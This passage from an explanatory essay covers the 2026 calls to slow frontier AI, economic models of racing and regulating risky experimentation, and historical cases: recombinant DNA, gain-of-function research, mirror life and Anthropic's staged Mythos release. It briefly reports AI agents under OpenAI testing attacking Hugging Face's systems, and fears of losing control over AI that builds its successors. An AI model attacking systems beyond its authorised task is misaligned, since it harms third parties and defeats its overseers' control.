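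In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their profits. They give no weight to deaths or to anyone else's losses, so they could race even when the hazard is far too high for society. If they counted even some of these losses, they would be more willing to pace. The model also assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. If each firm had to rely on its own estimate, the more optimistic one could cross the threshold by mistake, as in the unilateralist's curse.

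### The 2026 calls to pace AI

Some people in the AI industry describe their situation similarly. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

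The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The other was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

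The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators:** each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

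Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles the earlier argument for pausing once researchers have a powerful system to study.

The heads of several rival companies agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

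Critics questioned whether the companies should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that strict rules would protect large companies from newcomers that could not afford to comply.

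In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down purely for profit and the danger still falls, which partly addresses the suspicion about motives. But the model has only two firms and no newcomers, so it cannot show whether an agreement would also keep competitors out.

Such an agreement might also be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that US antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Amodei wanted the government to remove this obstacle, while Altman said companies could start work on safety without an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Outside evaluators are easier to defend, because a company can admit them without agreeing with its rivals on the pace of development.

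Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. A government that would prefer both countries to slow down may still race if it expects the other to.

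## Which rules can keep experimentation at a safe pace?

A developer that bears only part of the harm it may cause will want to move faster than is best for society, even if it has no rivals. With the payoffs from Gans's model, for example, a year of full use yields 1, a harmful technology also does 4 in damage each year, the second of two years counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and nobody can undo adoption. If the chance of harm is 20% and a study will detect half of all harmful technologies by the second year, adopting at once is worth 0.38 to society and waiting for the study is worth 0.45. But a developer that bears only 1.5 of the 4 in damage will adopt at once, because that is worth 1.33 to it and waiting is worth 0.68.

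A regulator could order the developer to wait. But the developer usually knows more about the technology than the regulator does, and a good rule should use that knowledge.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the rule that protects society best when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows, or how much of the harm the developer would bear. In their model, the developer learns both by scaling up the technology and by waiting, and it can never scale back. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path for scaling up.

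The best rule is an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the developer can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing and can act freely. In the example, the cap is zero in the first year and rises to full use in the second, unless the study has found harm.

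The speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. If the developer knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to make every decision itself, which is worth 0.45 to society in the example, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much whatever the developer knows. If the developer goes right up to the cap, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have learned something bad enough to outweigh its profits, and society, which has more to lose from harm, would want it to stop too. After a reassuring study, the developer in the example would hold back only if it thought harm was more than 67% likely, while society would want it to hold back above 25%. If the developer's own tests detected half of the harmful technologies that the study missed, the value to society would rise from 0.45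 to 0.59.

A tax is less reliable because its effect depends on the developer's motives. This developer gains 0.66 by adopting early, so a first-year tax of 0.7 would make it wait. A developer that bore only 1.1 of the damage would gain 0.77 and go ahead despite the tax. The regulator could set the tax high enough to stop every developer, but that would amount to a cap.

Other rules can match the guarantee. A regulator could keep the same cap and also charge developers that stop below it, to speed up useful technologies. But a developer that wanted to stop despite the charge would probably have a good reason, and the regulator would then do better to drop the charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.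 This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to change its mind may alter its behaviour to influence the new rule.

The proof assumes that the developer loses something if the technology turns out to be harmful. If the developer profited even then, it would always scale up to the cap, and its private knowledge would not help society. The regulator must also be able to enforce the cap and see how far the developer has scaled up the technology. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals in other countries. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will also set the cap too high.

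Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. In June 2026, they thought a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. The attack on Hugging Face came the next month. An incident like that is a reason to tighten an adaptive limit.

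### Taxes and temporary bans

A regulator that knows more about the likely damage can use a tax. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. If D is the yearly damage in a sector and F is the part its firms bear, the tax that corrects this each year is:

tax = μλη × (D − F) / (ρ − gₙ)

As before, μ is the probability that the technology leads to a disaster, λ is the hazard rate if it does, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ − gₙ is the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. The tax equals the expected harm to everyone else.

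In the example with 2.6% growth, consider a sector where a disaster would cause yearly damage of three times output, of which firms would bear 1.7 times output. Without a tax, these firms would adopt the technology after about 26 years, although waiting about 35 years would be best for society. The correct tax starts at 46% of what the sector could produce with the new technology and falls to 12% after 30 years without a disaster. In money terms, the tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is higher than the technology's growth rate, because otherwise the potential damage grows faster than people's confidence that the technology is safe.

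Setting a separate tax for each sector takes a lot of information. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption, but the firms with the least to lose will still adopt first, and they may be the ones that can do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

A regulator can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology by temporarily banning its use in those with the largest potential damage and letting the others choose freely. The ban ends on a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation, and that combining it with a single tax is generally better still. They call this a sandbox, but it doesn't involve the supervised trials that financial regulators use. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors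 are most dangerous. The European Union's AI Act relies on similar judgements, with stricter rules for uses such as policing, hiring and running critical infrastructure.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A society can also try to develop protective technologies before the dangers they protect against. Nick Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in 2002. For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until a protective technology arrives in 20 years:

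| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 10 | year 20 | 10% |
| Slow both to half speed | year 20 | year 40 | 18% |
| Double the speed of both | year 5 | year 10 | 5% |
| Delay the danger by five years | year 15 | year 20 | 5% |
| Bring protection forward by ten years | year 10 | year 10 | 0% |

Slowing everything down makes matters worse here because it lengthens the unprotected period, which is also why Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster growth. But a society that can tell the two technologies apart can develop them at different speeds.

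Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a harmful technology that may become safe as people develop laws, vaccines or other defences. They assume that making it safe is harder once it is widely used. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this version of the model, and waiting gives people time to develop defences as well as to learn about the technology.

In practice, it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A program that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Researchers may also need to work with a danger to defend against it, which is a central claim in the dispute over altered viruses described below.

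### Recombinant DNA

The best-known case of scientists limiting their own experiments began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in rodents. In 1971 other biologists warned Berg that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

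In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and using bacteria to copy DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also urged caution about copying any animal DNA this way. They could not enforce the moratorium, but it held until the following February, when about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

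The scientists at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with graded containment. Researchers could do most experiments if their precautions matched the estimated danger, but a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility used for deadly germs.

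Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. For the first such strains, NIH required that no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could survive in natural conditions. If someone spilled a test tube containing 10 billion, about 100 would survive. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent much of 1975 building a suitable strain, which needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. The weakened strain made experiments easier to undo, because researchers could expect any escaped organisms to die out.

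The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring:

- **Review of the bacteria:** in 1977, infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was so poorly adapted to the human gut that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ.
- **A test designed to find harm:** NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a P4 laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed them did not become infected, and the virus was far more dangerous in its natural form.
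- **Basic research:** in 1977, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made it less likely that bacteria would accidentally produce working animal proteins.

NIH relaxed the guidelines as this evidence accumulated. In 1976, copying the genes of most mammals required a P3 laboratory and weakened bacteria. NIH lowered many requirements at the end of 1978, and from 1980 most experiments with K-12 needed only a P1 laboratory. Nobody has traced an epidemic or an environmental disaster to this research. Bacteria carrying a human gene were producing insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin for patients in 1982.

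Scientists learned little about the danger during the seven-month moratorium. It gave them time to agree on rules, and most of the evidence came from the experiments that the rules then allowed. This process is close to an adaptive speed limit, except that the researchers who wanted to do the work set the first limits. They had the necessary expertise but also an interest in lenient rules. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda at Asilomar, so the meeting is a better model for preventing accidents than for preventing misuse.

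Some scientists thought even this much caution was a mistake. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, he complained at Asilomar that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Later evidence supports his view of K-12, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. A precaution can be sensible at the time even if it later proves unnecessary.

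The rules made research slower and more expensive, though nobody has a good estimate of the total burden. Some laboratories had to build special rooms or work with bacteria that were hard to grow. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until February 1977, while a panel of residents studied them. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England to use a P4 facility. A rival team that built its insulin gene from chemicals faced much lighter rules and succeeded first.

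The guidelines have lasted half a century, with many revisions. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and set fewer requirements for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The old guidelines apply to a method, joining DNA. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new policy would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Like the guidelines, it would be a condition of NIH funding, so laboratories that take no NIH money would not have to follow it.

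### Gain-of-function research

Limits on gain-of-function research have produced much less agreement. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the dispute is about those that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. The dispute began in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In people, H5N1 had an estimated death rate of about 60%, but it did not spread easily between them. Supporters hope the research will show which natural mutations to watch for and help scientists prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

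In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them, but no other federal department developed such a procedure.

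The three-year pause led to lengthy studies of the risks and benefits and to the review procedure, but not to a reliable estimate of how often pathogens escape. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no central record of laboratory accidents, and that institutions don't have to report some accidents to anyone outside. More complete reporting would have been useful whether or not the experiments continued. The dangers of these experiments are also harder to test safely than those of recombinant DNA. Scientists could use weakened bacteria to test whether foreign DNA made the bacteria dangerous, but a team that wants to know whether a flu virus can become contagious in mammals may have to create a contagious one.

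It is also unclear how much work the pause stopped. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that many studies appeared as soon as it ended, as if work had continued in the background.

A stricter policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH began ending or suspending projects. It suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and flagged another 172, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. The American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2025), wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

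The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July. It bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new one relies on the likely consequences of the research. This covers dangers nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to reviewers' judgement.

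Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until the agency issues its own guidance, which was due in late November. The agency had apparently not issued it by early December, so some projects may have been on hold for almost 18 months. The recombinant DNA guidelines moved experiments into lower-risk categories as evidence came in. The new policy has no similar process for the banned research, although officials must review the whole policy at least every four years. Officials have in effect decided that the banned experiments are not worth their risks, whatever further study finds.

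The ban also has gaps. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, and laboratories without federal funding don't have to comply. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates would prefer a public regulator independent of the agencies that fund the work, which only Congress could create.

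### Mirror life

In the case of mirror life, scientists have called for a halt before anyone can carry out the dangerous experiment. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

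In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic, and published a 299-page technical report to support the claim. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror germ. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It would find less to eat than ordinary bacteria do, but it could still use some nutrients, such as glycerol, that have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created" without compelling evidence that they are safe, as quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

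Some of them had a professional interest in the opposite conclusion. The biochemist Kate Adamala belonged to a group that received about $4 million in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell. In Think Global Health, two of the scientists repeated the group's estimate that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

The group asked other researchers to look for mistakes. One of them, Sebastian Oehm, told Zadeh that nobody had found an error that removed the danger. Others still disagree. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks natural organisms would easily outcompete a mirror bacterium, and worries that restrictions made 25 years in advance could prevent discoveries nobody can foresee. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, and has warned against hasty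 bans.

Scientists cannot confirm whether mirror bacteria would spread unchecked or infect many species unless they make the bacteria, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They can still study parts of the question, for example by testing how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules. But if those studies came out badly, nobody could safely make the bacteria to find out more, and a reassuring result would still leave some doubt. This resembles the earlier problem of a first trial that might be fatal, except that scientists expect little practical benefit from mirror organisms themselves. Society would therefore lose little by giving them up, even if the danger is unlikely.

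The benefits lost to a ban depend mainly on how much related research it covers. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Expert advice in the UK Government's *Mirror life* recommends clearly distinguishing these components from anything that can reproduce. But the same tools may lead to both. A mirror ribosome could make drug discovery much faster, and John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, says it would also shorten the 10-to-30-year estimate for mirror life. WHO (2026) names mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (complete sets of genes and proteins) as possible key steps towards mirror life.

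International bodies have responded quickly to the danger of mirror organisms, considering how far off it is. BBC Science Focus reported that in March 2026 the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global forum to develop rules, and noted that laboratories had already built several of the parts needed to make such organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies cannot fund it. Scientists and officials discussed further measures in Singapore in September.

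No binding global ban exists, and scientists have not agreed on which research to prohibit. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny step by step as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce. This would work like the graded containment of the 1970s, except that the last step would stay off limits.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

AI developers have also begun to release some products in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing, citing a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

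The restriction was partly an attempt at differential technology development, since it gave defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws. It also gave outsiders time to assess the claimed danger. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in the ability to find them.

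Two months was not long enough to fix most of the flaws the project found. By November, Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to a critical review described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The list may have missed some recent fixes, but the head start was still less useful than the number of discoveries suggests. A longer restriction would have given maintainers more time, as long as no rival released a similar model first.

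The main drawback was that everyone outside the selected group waited two months for a more capable model and had to rely on others to secure the software they used. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss. Anthropic also decided when the restriction should end, although it stood to profit from the wider release. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator sets the cap because such a developer will tend to move too soon.
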